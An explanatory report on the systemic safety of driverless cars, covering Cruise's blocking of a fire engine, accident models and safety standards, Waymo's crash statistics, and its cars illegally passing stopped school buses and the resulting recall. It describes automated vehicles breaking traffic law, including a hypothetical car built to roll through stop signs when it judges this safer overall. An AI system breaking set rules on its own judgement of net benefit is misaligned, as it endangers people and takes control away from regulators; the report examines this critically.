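# Systemic safety of automated agents in legal and social institutions

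## What systemic safety means when a machine takes a human role

Systemic safety concerns a machine's effects on the whole system of people, rules and organisations around it, not just the machine's own performance. The idea comes from engineers who studied accidents in chemical plants, aircraft and spacecraft. It now matters in practice for automated agents because they do jobs that people used to do, such as driving a taxi, setting a price, checking a welfare claim or handling a company's email. Each of these jobs belongs to an institution that was designed with humans in mind, such as traffic law, a market or a welfare office. An institution here means a lasting set of rules, roles and means of enforcement.

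An incident in San Francisco shows how a machine can avoid a crash and still cause trouble. At about four in the morning on 5 April 2022, a fire engine on its way to a fire needed to use the opposite lane to pass a garbage truck. A driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, was coming the other way. It stopped beside the garbage truck, which avoided a collision but blocked the road. A crew member wrote in the San Francisco Fire Department's *Unusual Occurrence* (2023) reports that "Engine 12 was dead in the water" until the garbage collector ran back to the truck.

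After a Cruise car blocked a fire engine, the City of San Francisco complained to the state regulator in *San Francisco's Comments on the Draft Resolution Approving Cruise LLC's Application* (2022) that any human driver would be expected to reverse. Cruise replied that the car had yielded correctly and called for remote help, and that the engine was moving again after about 25 seconds, according to Wired's *An Autonomous Car Blocked a Fire Truck Responding to an Emergency* (2022). Both accounts can be true, and the delay was short. But the car did what its designers wanted, so a search for a broken part would find nothing.

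### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has spent much of her career studying accidents in which nothing broke. Her book *Engineering a Safer World* distinguishes two properties that engineers often confuse. Reliability is the probability that something meets its specified requirements over time and under given conditions. Safety is the absence of accidents, meaning unplanned and unacceptable losses. A system can have one without the other. The Mars Polar Lander, for example, crashed with every part in working order. When its legs unfolded during descent, the movement produced spurious signals, which is normal for such legs. The software interpreted the signals as a landing, as its specification required, and shut down the engines.

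The 2014 explosion at Shell's Moerdijk plant in the Netherlands, described in Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026), is closer to the fire engine case. Operators were restarting a reactor and warming it with ethylbenzene, which everyone believed could not react with the catalyst. That had once been true, but the catalyst's composition had changed over the years and nobody had retested it. Gas formed and the pressure rose. Then the liquid in a connected vessel passed its maximum level, and an automatic protection system closed the line to the flare to keep liquid out of it. This also trapped the gas. The pressure rose faster than the relief valves could release it, and the reactor exploded. Here too, a protective device went into the state its designers considered safe, and in doing so closed the only way out for something else.

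*A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* (2004) introduces Leveson's alternative, STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), which treats safety as a problem of control. A chemical plant exists to make chemicals, and not poisoning the neighbours is a constraint on how it may do so. Controllers, which can be people, programs or whole organisations, enforce such constraints. Each controller works from a model of what it controls, issues commands based on that model and corrects the model through feedback. Losses happen when a controller's model is wrong, when feedback is late or missing, or when the commands themselves are bad. Controllers form a hierarchy in which operators control the reactor, managers supervise the operators and inspectors oversee the managers. In STAMP, risk depends on how well these controls enforce the constraints, not on the odds that some part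 will fail.

By Cruise's account, the software had recognised the fire engine and yielded. It lacked an effective constraint to keep a path open. That diagnosis is easy in hindsight, but it is less clear how much the method helps in advance with machine learning. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), which favours STAMP for AI, leaves open whether it will work on systems whose behaviour comes from examples rather than a written procedure. The lander's software, by contrast, had written requirements that an investigator could compare it with.

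The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in the 1980s that accidents are inevitable in systems with two features: parts that interact in ways nobody foresees, and tight coupling, where a change in one part quickly upsets the others. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, agree that these features matter but not that they make accidents inevitable. They say Perrow considered only one remedy, redundancy, which adds complexity. Designers can also loosen the coupling. For example, air traffic controllers divide the sky into sectors with strict handovers and keep aircraft far enough apart that somebody has time to correct a mistake. Redundancy gives little protection against a common-cause failure, in which many units fail together because they share a design, a supplier or a trigger. They cite an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three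 engines at once because mechanics had left the O-rings off all three oil plugs. A thousand cars with the same software could likewise fail together because of a single fault.

### What the rules take for granted

Traffic law depends, first of all, on having someone to talk to. On 30 April 2022 another Cruise car stopped for about five minutes in an intersection where a crew was repairing rail signals. According to the city's filing, the workers had no way of reaching anyone at the company. California's procedure for traffic tickets also required a driver. For most moving violations, an officer had to write down the driver's name, address and court date, could demand a thumbprint from a driver without identification, and needed the driver's signature. The city concluded in 2022 that police could not cite a driverless car for most moving violations.

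The law also relies on judgement. Brad Templeton, in *Cruise Robotaxi delays SFFD fire truck* (2022), points out that the letter of the law tells drivers to pull over and stop for a fire engine, which the car tried to do as far as the parked cars let it. Clearing the lane would have meant backing into an intersection, which may not be within the letter of the law but is within its spirit. Leveson calls human operators' behaviour "unreliable but safe" when they depart from a procedure because following it would cause an accident. Legislators count on people to do this, so they leave some wording vague. Lawyers call this vagueness open texture, meaning that words such as "reasonable" or "careful" get their meaning case by case. Vague wording also leaves room for bad judgement. California allowed stops away from the curb where "reasonably necessary", and by the city's account Cruise read those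 words as covering a passenger who was standing at an empty loading zone, a reading the city called absurd.

In 2022, a human driver who ran a red light in San Francisco faced a $490 fine and a point on their licence, while a driverless car faced no penalty. Legislators could extend the fine to the company, but $490 would deter General Motors less than it deters a commuter, and the car has no driving licence to suspend. Any deterrent therefore has to affect the company's permits, liability or reputation.

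Finally, the rules depend on drivers learning from penalties. A robotaxi's driving changes only if its engineers find out about the violation. The city noted that without tickets, the authorities also lost a source of statewide data on how often these cars broke the rules. In STAMP's terms, a ticket is both a command and feedback, and California had neither. One advantage of a fleet is that a good correction can reach every car, whereas human drivers have to learn one by one, but an uncorrected fault is also in every car.

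### Levels, limits and stops

The engineering body SAE International sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and brakes while a human watches the road the whole time. At Level 3, the system drives in certain conditions, and the human must take over when prompted. Level 4 systems, which include robotaxis, need no human standing by but work only within set conditions. Level 5 would work everywhere, and Wired reported in 2022 that many in the industry no longer expected anyone to build it. From here on, "automated driving system" means hardware and software that does all the driving within set conditions, with no human driver on watch.

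The set conditions (roads, weather, speeds) make up the system's operational design domain. When the car cannot continue safely, it enters a stable state called a minimal risk condition, usually by stopping. San Francisco complained that stopping is not always the right choice.

A car in difficulty can also call for remote assistance from a human who gives it information or advice but does not steer. Waymo, the robotaxi firm owned by Google's parent Alphabet, says it has about 70 assistants on duty at any time for more than 3,000 cars, or one for every forty-odd, according to Axios's *Shooting chaos puts spotlight on Waymo's remote human operators* (2026). That is enough as long as the cars get into trouble separately. During a blackout in San Francisco in December 2025, many needed help at once, and Waymo told city supervisors that the surge of requests had slowed its responses, according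 to the SFCTA's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. The cars were coupled, in Perrow's sense, because they depended on the same assistants. Senator Edward Markey (2026) asked companies about their standards for remote assistants and found that these differ a good deal.

### How the standards define safety

*Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024), by an engineer and a law professor, compares three standards that developers use. ISO 26262, from 2018, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. Risk combines the probability and severity of harm, and harm means injury to people. A hazard must come from malfunctioning behaviour, meaning a failure or behaviour the designers did not intend. The car in front of Engine 12 did not malfunction in this sense. Engineers using the standard also rate hazards partly by controllability, which is awkward to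 apply to a car with nobody at the controls.

ISO 21448, from 2022, keeps the definition of safety but adds hazards caused by a "functional insufficiency", which is either a gap in the specification or a limit of the technology. This addition fits the fire engine case better. The American vehicle safety regulator, NHTSA (2026), used the same term in a July letter to developers after finding a pattern of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Koopman and Widen object that ISO 21448 still treats crashes as the main kind of loss and relies on developers being able to find enough of the dangerous situations before release.

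UL 4600, which covers autonomous vehicles, is broader. It addresses the vehicle's total risk and counts damage to property, animals and the environment as losses. But it defines "safe" by reference to the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. The developer writes the safety case, and so has a lot of room to decide what "safe" means.

Koopman and Widen think all three deal only partly with four jobs that used to fall to the driver. The first is coping with an open world. If public roads present very many dangers that are each very rare, no amount of testing will cover them all. For example, a system that has encountered few people in yellow clothing may fail to recognise a construction worker in yellow as a person. The second is enforcing the system's own limits. A pilot decides not to fly into a storm, but a driverless car must detect for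 itself that it has left its operational design domain, perhaps in a sudden downpour on a day with a sunny forecast. The third is fitting into what they call an ad hoc system of systems, the mix of traffic, roadworks and emergency services that nobody designed as a whole. The fourth is respecting legal and ethical constraints even where breaking them might reduce total harm.

Koopman and Widen propose to define acceptable safety as meeting every safety constraint in a set, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is a limit on risk, or on some other aspect of the system, that comes from the people the system affects. Losses include "negative societal externalities", such as a blocked street, and patterns count as well as single events. One of their sample rules is that a car should leave the travel lane when a fire engine with its siren on is near, whatever the software estimates about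 the chance of a collision. On 5 April 2022 parked cars made that impossible. Under the rule, stopping would not have been good enough, but the rule would not have settled what the car should do instead. Koopman and Widen also say little about who decides which constraints to include, and they offer the proposal as the start of a discussion.

### The case for net risk

Many people would judge a driverless car by its net risk, meaning its total expected harm compared with that of human drivers, regardless of who suffers the harm or how it arises. Koopman and Widen themselves note that Waymo and Cruise both made this their main public measure. Templeton defends it on moral grounds in his piece on the fire engine. He argues that nobody was hurt, that many things delay fire engines, and that robotaxis have to drive on real roads to improve, while human drivers keep killing people. If robotaxis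 will eventually be much safer, slowing their rollout over a few clumsy encounters means more people will die, though we will never know which deaths the delay caused.

Constraints also conflict. In Leveson's own example, a train door must never open away from a platform, but must open anywhere in an evacuation. Somebody has to rank the two constraints, and the natural way is by expected harm.

The disagreement is clearest in a hypothetical from Koopman and Widen, in which automation halves all road deaths but doubles pedestrian deaths. If 100 people died before, 18 of them pedestrians, then 50 would die now, 36 of them pedestrians, and deaths among everyone else would fall from 82 to 14. Someone who cares only about net risk would see 50 fewer deaths as an improvement. Koopman and Widen expect many people to still find the result unacceptable, because it makes people in cars safer by putting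 pedestrians at greater risk.

Both positions are reasonable, but the fire engine is an easier case than their disagreement suggests. Templeton's argument is about whether to hold back the whole technology, and it gives no reason to leave a known fault unfixed. He also allows that a major delay of a kind no human driver would have caused "would be another story", which amounts to a safety constraint. Koopman and Widen include a limit on net risk among their possible constraints, but deny that meeting it is enough. Comparing the risk with that of human drivers is also difficult in practice, because a fair human baseline is hard to construct and crash statistics leave out a fire engine that was blocked but not hit.

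### How an American recall works

American vehicle law lets NHTSA act when a vehicle breaks a federal safety standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk; the test is not net risk. The standards mostly concern conventional equipment, and many assume a driver. The brake rules, for example, specify forces on a pedal, as Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability* explains. NHTSA is revising the standards, and its *Trump's Transportation Department to AV Developers* (2026) announced work on the first performance standards for automated driving. Until those exist, most of the regulatory pressure on driverless cars comes from the rules on defects.

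A defect case usually starts with a pattern of incidents. NHTSA opens a preliminary evaluation, may move on to a fuller engineering analysis, and can then request a recall and eventually order one. More often the manufacturer acts first. Once it decides that a safety defect exists, it has five working days to report the defect to NHTSA, and it must provide a free remedy. For software the remedy is often an update, so a recall may not take any cars off the road, and a robotaxi company that owns its fleet may finish the repair before the public hears about it. Koopman and Widen report that NHTSA has not historically weighed a vehicle's net risk when deciding these cases. One recall concerned a system whose programming let it roll through stop signs at up to 5.6 miles per hour, which is also illegal for human drivers.

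## Waymo's crash record

Robotaxis do best on net risk, and Waymo has published more evidence on it than any other company. Waymo's safety page compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas. By the end of June 2026, the comparison covered 271.3 million miles driven without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Over that distance, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes causing a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had. They also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag went off. These figures include crashes regardless of who was at fault.

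The number of crashes behind each percentage varies a lot. Waymo's figures imply that human drivers would have had about 58 serious crashes over the same distance, while its own cars had three. For crashes with any injury, the numbers are about 1,024 and 183. Three crashes are few enough for luck to matter. The true average for such a fleet could be anywhere from about 0.6 to 8.8, so the real reduction could be anywhere from 85% to 99%. Results for single cities are even less certain. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two serious crashes in the 8.6 million miles it drove there. About one in seven human fleets driving that distance would have had none by luck.

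### Who did the studies

Waymo's own researchers developed the method in two peer-reviewed papers. *Comparison of Waymo rider-only crash data to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2024) covered the first 7.1 million driverless miles. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) extended this to 56.7 million miles and eleven types of crash. Injuries to pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists were all significantly less frequent than in the human benchmarks, and no type of crash was significantly more frequent. Both papers use crash data from the reports that NHTSA has required since 2021 under its Standing General Order, and mileage data from Waymo.

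Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers, worked with Waymo on a study of liability claims. A liability claim requires someone to allege that the driver was responsible, so claims come closer to measuring fault than crash counts do.

The most independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which American motor insurers fund. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles with 222 billion miles driven by humans, though it still had to rely on Waymo for the company's mileage.

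| Study | Driverless miles | Outcome | Reduction (95% interval where given) | Who was behind it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kusano and colleagues, 2024 | 7.1 million | Crashes reported to police | 55% | Waymo |
| | | Crashes with any injury | 80% | |
| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | 56.7 million | Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections | 96% (87–99%) | Waymo |
| | | Airbag crashes between vehicles at intersections | 91% (76–98%) | |
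| Swiss Re study | 25.3 million | Property damage claims | 88% | Waymo and Swiss Re |
| | | Bodily injury claims | 92% | |
| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | 50 million | Crashes a person would report to police | 68% (60–75%) | IIHS |
| | | Crashes with a nonfatal injury | 81% (68–89%) | |

Waymo's results may not hold for other companies, which do not publish enough mileage data to calculate a crash rate. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used early mileage that Waymo and Cruise had filed with Californian regulators to compare their crash rates with that of Uber drivers in San Francisco. Waymo's rate was lower than the Uber drivers', and Cruise's was significantly higher. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids the need for mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types across every company that files reports. Its results are broadly consistent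 with Waymo's, but a mix of crash types cannot show how often a company's cars crash.

### Building a human baseline

A human crash rate is calculated from a count of crashes and a count of miles, and either count can be wrong. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. That is one crash per 200 miles, but one crashed car per 100 miles. Researchers know only a robotaxi fleet's own miles, so they count its crashed cars, and they have to count humans' crashes the same way. Crashes in American police reports involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing crashes per mile for humans with crashed cars per mile for robotaxis makes the robotaxis look nearly twice as bad as they are.

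The human baseline also has to come from similar roads. Waymo's researchers take police-reported crashes and traffic estimates from the counties where its cars run, keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the parts of a city where Waymo drives most, since dense districts have more crashes per mile. This matters a great deal in San Francisco, where Waymo's baseline is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles and the IIHS study by Teoh and colleagues uses 1.27. The IIHS study covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, and does not weight it by district or correct for unreported crashes. The two studies also cover different years and treat minor injuries differently. Against its own baseline, Waymo has 90% fewer injury crashes than humans in San Francisco, while the IIHS figures imply about 76% fewer. For all crashes that a person would report, the IIHS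 reduction there is only 35%.

NHTSA estimates that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so Waymo divides the human injury crash rate by 0.68, which raises it by nearly half. Without the correction, the overall human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's advantage would shrink from 82% to 74%. Some correction is clearly fair, because Waymo has to report every injury crash and human drivers often don't report theirs. But 32% is a national estimate, and nobody knows how well it fits these five cities. Waymo doesn't correct the human rates for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly safer than they are.

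Teoh and colleagues addressed the same problem by removing robotaxi crashes that a human driver would not have reported. They read the companies' descriptions of 736 crashes and kept the 159 that they judged a reasonable person would have reported to the police, disregarding the cars' expensive sensors and company branding. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 of the 736 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is about 80% higher than the human rate of 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles. After the filtering, 64 Waymo crashes remained, or 1.28 per million miles, which is 68% lower than the human rate.

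The results depend heavily on how the authors judged which crashes were reportable. Two of the three had to agree on each case, and they kept doubtful cases in the count, which makes Waymo's record look worse. To check their judgements, they looked for signs that the police had been involved, and found them in 68% of the crashes they had called reportable and 16% of the others. However, the companies had redacted parts of nearly all the descriptions, and the authors say that reading them by hand cannot continue as fleets grow.

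The last choice is how severe a crash must be to count. A high threshold avoids most of the reporting problem but leaves few crashes to study. It also tends to favour Waymo, as the rise from 55% to 80% in the 2024 paper shows, partly because of the kinds of crash that remain. In Waymo's latest figures, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers. The difference was smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 compared with 169, and these now make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. In the IIHS data, Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 91% less often than human drivers did. They were hit from behind 40% less often, but that difference could be due to chance. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a review of 78 crashes serious enough to injure someone or set off an airbag, likewise found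 that many involved serious mistakes by the other driver.

Two objections to the baseline remain. Half of the Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes had nobody inside, so there were fewer people to hurt. That inflates the injury result, but airbags go off in empty cars too, and Waymo's airbag result is just as good. The average human driver is also a low standard, since the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Swiss Re also used a higher standard, drivers of recent cars, and the reductions were almost the same, at 86% for property claims and 90% for injury claims. Nobody has produced a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers, because nobody records how many miles they drive.

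### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so a fleet has to drive much farther to show that it is safer than humans on this measure. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, calculated how far. If human driving results in r deaths per mile, a fleet with the same death rate would drive n miles without a death with probability e^(−rn). For 95% confidence that the fleet is safer, this probability must be 5% or less, so rn must be at least about 3. They used the American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so n must be at least 3 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million miles.

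Waymo had driven almost exactly that far by the end of June 2026. But that distance is enough only for a fleet with no deaths, and Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. NBC Bay Area reported the first fatal crash involving a driverless car, in San Francisco in January 2025, and Boing Boing (2025) reported another in Tempe, Arizona. In August 2026 a man in Dallas died after a car hit him and he then struck a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026). Reyes Law, a Texas law firm, counts these three crashes and says that nobody has proved what caused them. Waymo's comparison includes crashes regardless of fault, so a comparable test of deaths has to include all three. With three deaths, the required distance rises from 275 million miles to about 710 million.

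The IIHS data give a better baseline for city streets than the national death rate. Human-driven vehicles in Waymo's areas, excluding freeways, were in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or 2.2 per 100 million miles. At that rate, they would have been in about six over Waymo's 271.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had been in two by then, as the Dallas crash came later. A fleet only as safe as human drivers would be in two or fewer about 6% of the time. The evidence therefore suggests fewer deaths, but it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. The human figures also cover 2021 to 2024 and are not weighted by district. Waymo says it has not yet driven enough miles to draw a conclusion about deaths.

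The 271.3 million miles include years of driving on older software. Waymo pools them because splitting them by version would leave too few crashes to analyse. The total is therefore a better description of the fleet's history than of the current version.

Simulation can provide evidence about fatal crashes despite the small number of deaths in Waymo's record. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in place of each driver. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about how the software handles human mistakes, but not about mistakes that only the software would make, because every crash in the sample began with a human.

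### The Santa Monica collision

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 a.m., an empty Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned into the next street, where five cars were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and ran across the road between it and the car in front. The Waymo was travelling at 17 miles per hour in a 25 mph zone. It braked but still hit her, and she walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistant in Michigan called 911.

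Waymo said afterwards that the car had slowed to under 6 miles per hour before it hit her, and that a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14. The second number comes from a model of a driver who is sober and already looking at the danger, which is a stricter standard than the average driver. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) explains that the company wanted a stricter standard because the safety of its cars would never be in question if they only had to beat drivers at their worst.

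The comparison is a reasonable test of reactions, and the car probably did react faster than a person could. But the model places the human driver on the same street at the same speed, and estimates only how quickly that person would brake. A careful driver might have gone more slowly past a line of parents dropping off children. The car had left a 15-mile-per-hour zone only about 40 feet before the point of impact. On Waymo's figures, the braking that slowed it from 17 to 6 miles per hour would have stopped a car doing 15 within the same distance. Plenty of human drivers would have gone faster than 17, so this does not make the car worse than average. But the result depends on when the comparison starts, and Waymo chose to start it after the car's speed was set. The NTSB has not yet determined a cause, and NHTSA has opened its own preliminary evaluation.

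### What a crash rate leaves out

Waymo's comparison includes only crashes in which something touched its car. If a robotaxi causes two other cars to hit each other but isn't touched itself, the crash does not count. Boing Boing describes an investigation by the television station Arizona's Family that found at least one such crash, in Chandler. Waymo has a fair reason for the rule, because police records also leave out human drivers whose cars weren't touched, but the comparison therefore omits this kind of harm for both robotaxis and human drivers.

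The crash rate doesn't count illegal driving that doesn't cause a crash, such as passing a stopped school bus, or incidents such as blocking a fire engine. The same investigation found that Waymo's cars often drove in ways that police officers thought deserved a ticket, but that many never got one.

A total also doesn't show who bears the risk. Waymo reports 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, 86% fewer with cyclists and 82% fewer with motorcyclists, so it is not making passengers safer at the expense of people on foot. The IIHS study could not confirm the result for cyclists because it had only three crashes to analyse. Koopman and Widen are concerned about how incidents are distributed among neighbourhoods. Of 74 robotaxi incidents that San Francisco's fire department had reported, 11 were in or near the Tenderloin, a small, poor district with an unusually high number of emergency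 calls.

They also point out that buses and trains are far safer than cars, so robotaxis could increase deaths by drawing passengers away from them. At Waymo's current injury rate, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes increased. That is unlikely if most passengers would otherwise have taken an Uber, but more plausible if many would have taken the bus, since those trips replace hardly any human driving.

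### Should lives saved decide the matter?

Waymo answers most of these complaints by arguing that the benefit is too large to wait for. In an update covering 170 million miles, it estimated that its cars were preventing about one serious-injury crash every eight days, and cited medical professionals who call this kind of record a public health breakthrough. It also relies on a RAND model in which releasing cars when they were only slightly safer than humans prevented more harm than waiting years for much safer ones.

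For the cities where Waymo already operates, this argument is very strong. Any safety case for taking the cars off the road there has to weigh the harms missing from crash data against some 55 serious crashes avoided. Even Koopman and Widen report that no blocking of an emergency crew in San Francisco had been definitively shown to have led to an injury. The argument is weaker for a new city or another company, as Cruise's early record suggests. An average over millions of ordinary miles is also weak evidence about the rare day when hundreds of cars fail at once.

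Koopman and Widen's best argument against relying on net risk alone is a thought experiment about a car that rolls through stop signs whenever it judges the junction to be clear. In their example, a study shows that this prevents rear-end collisions and makes the roads safer overall. They think that people would still see an unreasonable risk in a machine programmed to break the law, and that a company whose car then hit a pedestrian it had failed to detect would face a negligence claim. Waymo does not treat the crash record as sufficient either. It says on its safety page that the comparison with human drivers is not meant to settle what level of safety is reasonable, and that it uses its safety case to decide whether new software is safe enough before release.

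## School buses, closed lanes and police signals

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm, a hinged stop sign on the driver's side, is out. They must stay stopped until the signals go off. The rule requires little judgement, and a school bus is easy to see. Driving past a bus while its signals are on seldom causes a crash, but the law forbids it because a child may step out from in front of the bus, where other drivers cannot see them.

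### Violations in Atlanta and Austin

A video recorded in Atlanta on 22 September 2025 prompted the federal regulator, NHTSA, to investigate. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes how the Waymo came out of a side street on the bus's right, where children were getting off. The car stopped at first, then steered right to clear the front corner of the bus, turned left in front of it and drove away down its left side. On the way it passed the crossing arm, a bar that keeps children from walking close to the front of the bus, and then the stop arm.

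NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of that one report. Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week, and the agency thought similar incidents had very likely happened already. School officials soon reported some. The Austin school district in Texas documented 19 violations and Atlanta's public schools recorded six, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street. Videos from Atlanta show cars crossing a double yellow line at least three times to get around a bus, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025). In the other Atlanta videos, the cars slowed or stopped and then carried on. Nobody was hurt in either city.

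Phil Koopman, the engineer who co-wrote the critique of safety standards with Widen, points out in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that Austin's buses carry cameras that record passing cars automatically, while Atlanta depended on somebody noticing. A district with no cameras and no witness would have reported no incidents, so Austin's higher count does not mean that the cars behaved worse there.

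Atlanta's police mailed Waymo six notices of $1,000 each, and Austin's tickets were $300 each, so the fines totalled less than $12,000 even if Austin ticketed all 19 violations. The Austin school district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November Tanya Topka, who runs NHTSA's defects office, asked the company in an email, *School Bus Follow Up Austin* (2025), whether it had done so, had a software fix and would file a recall.

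Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. It believed its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, cited the company's low rate of injury crashes with pedestrians but accepted that its vehicles should behave better around buses.

Atlanta's schools told bus drivers to check that driverless cars had stopped completely before opening the doors, according to Axios' *Waymo cars passed Atlanta school buses at least 6 times* (2025). This gave bus drivers an extra task because of one company's cars. It also offered limited protection, because many of these cars had stopped and then started moving again.

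### The cause and the recall

Waymo explained the fault in a recall filing of 10 December, published as NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The company designs its cars not to hold up what it calls priority vehicles, which include public and school buses. On 20 August it released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do. With that software, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, so it moved off.

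Each of these features makes sense by itself. San Francisco complained that the Cruise car in front of Engine 12 had failed to clear a path. Waymo had given its cars a feature meant to prevent obstructions, and the feature sent some of them past children. Leveson's method is good at describing this kind of accident, in which two controls conflict and nobody has ranked them properly. After the fix, staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on takes priority over getting out of the way.

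Waymo's engineers identified the problem in October, and on 30 October a company committee decided to send out a software correction ahead of the normal schedule. It reached the first cars on 5 November and the last on 17 November. On 2 December, Waymo's safety board reviewed the evidence, including figures on how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, and decided that a recall was warranted. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the corrected software. Waymo owned them all, so there were no customers to notify.

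Waymo linked 12 citations to this fault, all for incidents between 25 September and 14 November. The two school districts had counted 25 violations by then. Some of the difference probably comes from violations that led to no citation, but it is unclear whether the August software explains all 25. Atlanta's count also starts in May, before Waymo released that software.

### East Oltorf Street, 12 January 2026

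The National Transportation Safety Board opened its own inquiry. The board cannot order a recall, and companies and regulators can ignore its recommendations. Koopman expected the final report to take one to two years. The board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), covers an incident in Austin that happened eight weeks after Waymo finished updating its cars.

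At about 7:55 a.m. a school bus heading west on East Oltorf Street stopped in the right lane to pick up children. Its red lights were flashing and both its stop arms were out. The road has no central divider, so traffic in both directions had to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear.

An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it. The Waymo, still stationary, sent a remote assistant the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed eastbound, in the lane to the Waymo's right. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended, and the car behind it did the same. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus were not Waymo's.

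The car's driving software worked well at first. It stopped the car before anyone else stopped, and when it could not interpret the scene, it kept the car still and requested help. The weak point was the next step, where a one-word answer from a person more than a thousand miles away was enough to set the car moving. A wrong "Yes" would have delayed an empty car by perhaps a minute, while a wrong "No" sent it past a bus that was loading children. Because the second error was so much worse, Waymo could have required a second opinion before the car moved, or kept it stopped for as long as its cameras showed a stop arm.

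The NTSB has not explained why the assistant made the error. Four cars had already gone past, which may have made the signals look inactive, though this is a guess. Remote assistance is useful because cars that stay stopped whenever their software is uncertain block streets. But a human check only adds safety if the human is more reliable than the software on the question being checked, and here the software's cautious response was correct.

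In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, NHTSA had already told Waymo to describe the role of remote assistance at stopped school buses and the criteria by which a car or an assistant could decide to proceed. The recall dealt with cars that moved because they calculated that they were in the way. On 12 January the car moved because of a wrong answer, so the November fix could have worked as Waymo intended without preventing this violation. Two days later, the district reported another incident, involving a bus on a special-needs route.

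Human drivers don't always stop for school buses either. On East Oltorf Street, five other cars passed the bus, four of them while the Waymo was stopped. A robotaxi that passed buses as often as those drivers did could truthfully be called average. But this one stop doesn't show how often drivers pass buses, because the NTSB counted the six vehicles that passed and gave no figure for those that waited. The fifth car had been behind the Waymo, and its driver may have taken the robotaxi's departure as a sign that it was fine to go.

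### Whether the fix worked

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. The agency closed its earlier investigation at the same time. It said it opened the new one because most of the school bus incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, the day Waymo said every car had the software fix. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the agency lists eight citations from the Austin district but keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

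"Most" is hard to interpret without that total. The faulty software was in wide use for about two months before the fix, while nearly a year passed between the fix and the query. People were also watching for violations by then, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if the rate had fallen a lot. Still, the fix was supposed to end the behaviour, and a large number of further incidents would be a poor result whatever the rate per mile. NHTSA has not concluded that the fix failed. It will look at what caused the later incidents and can press for another recall.

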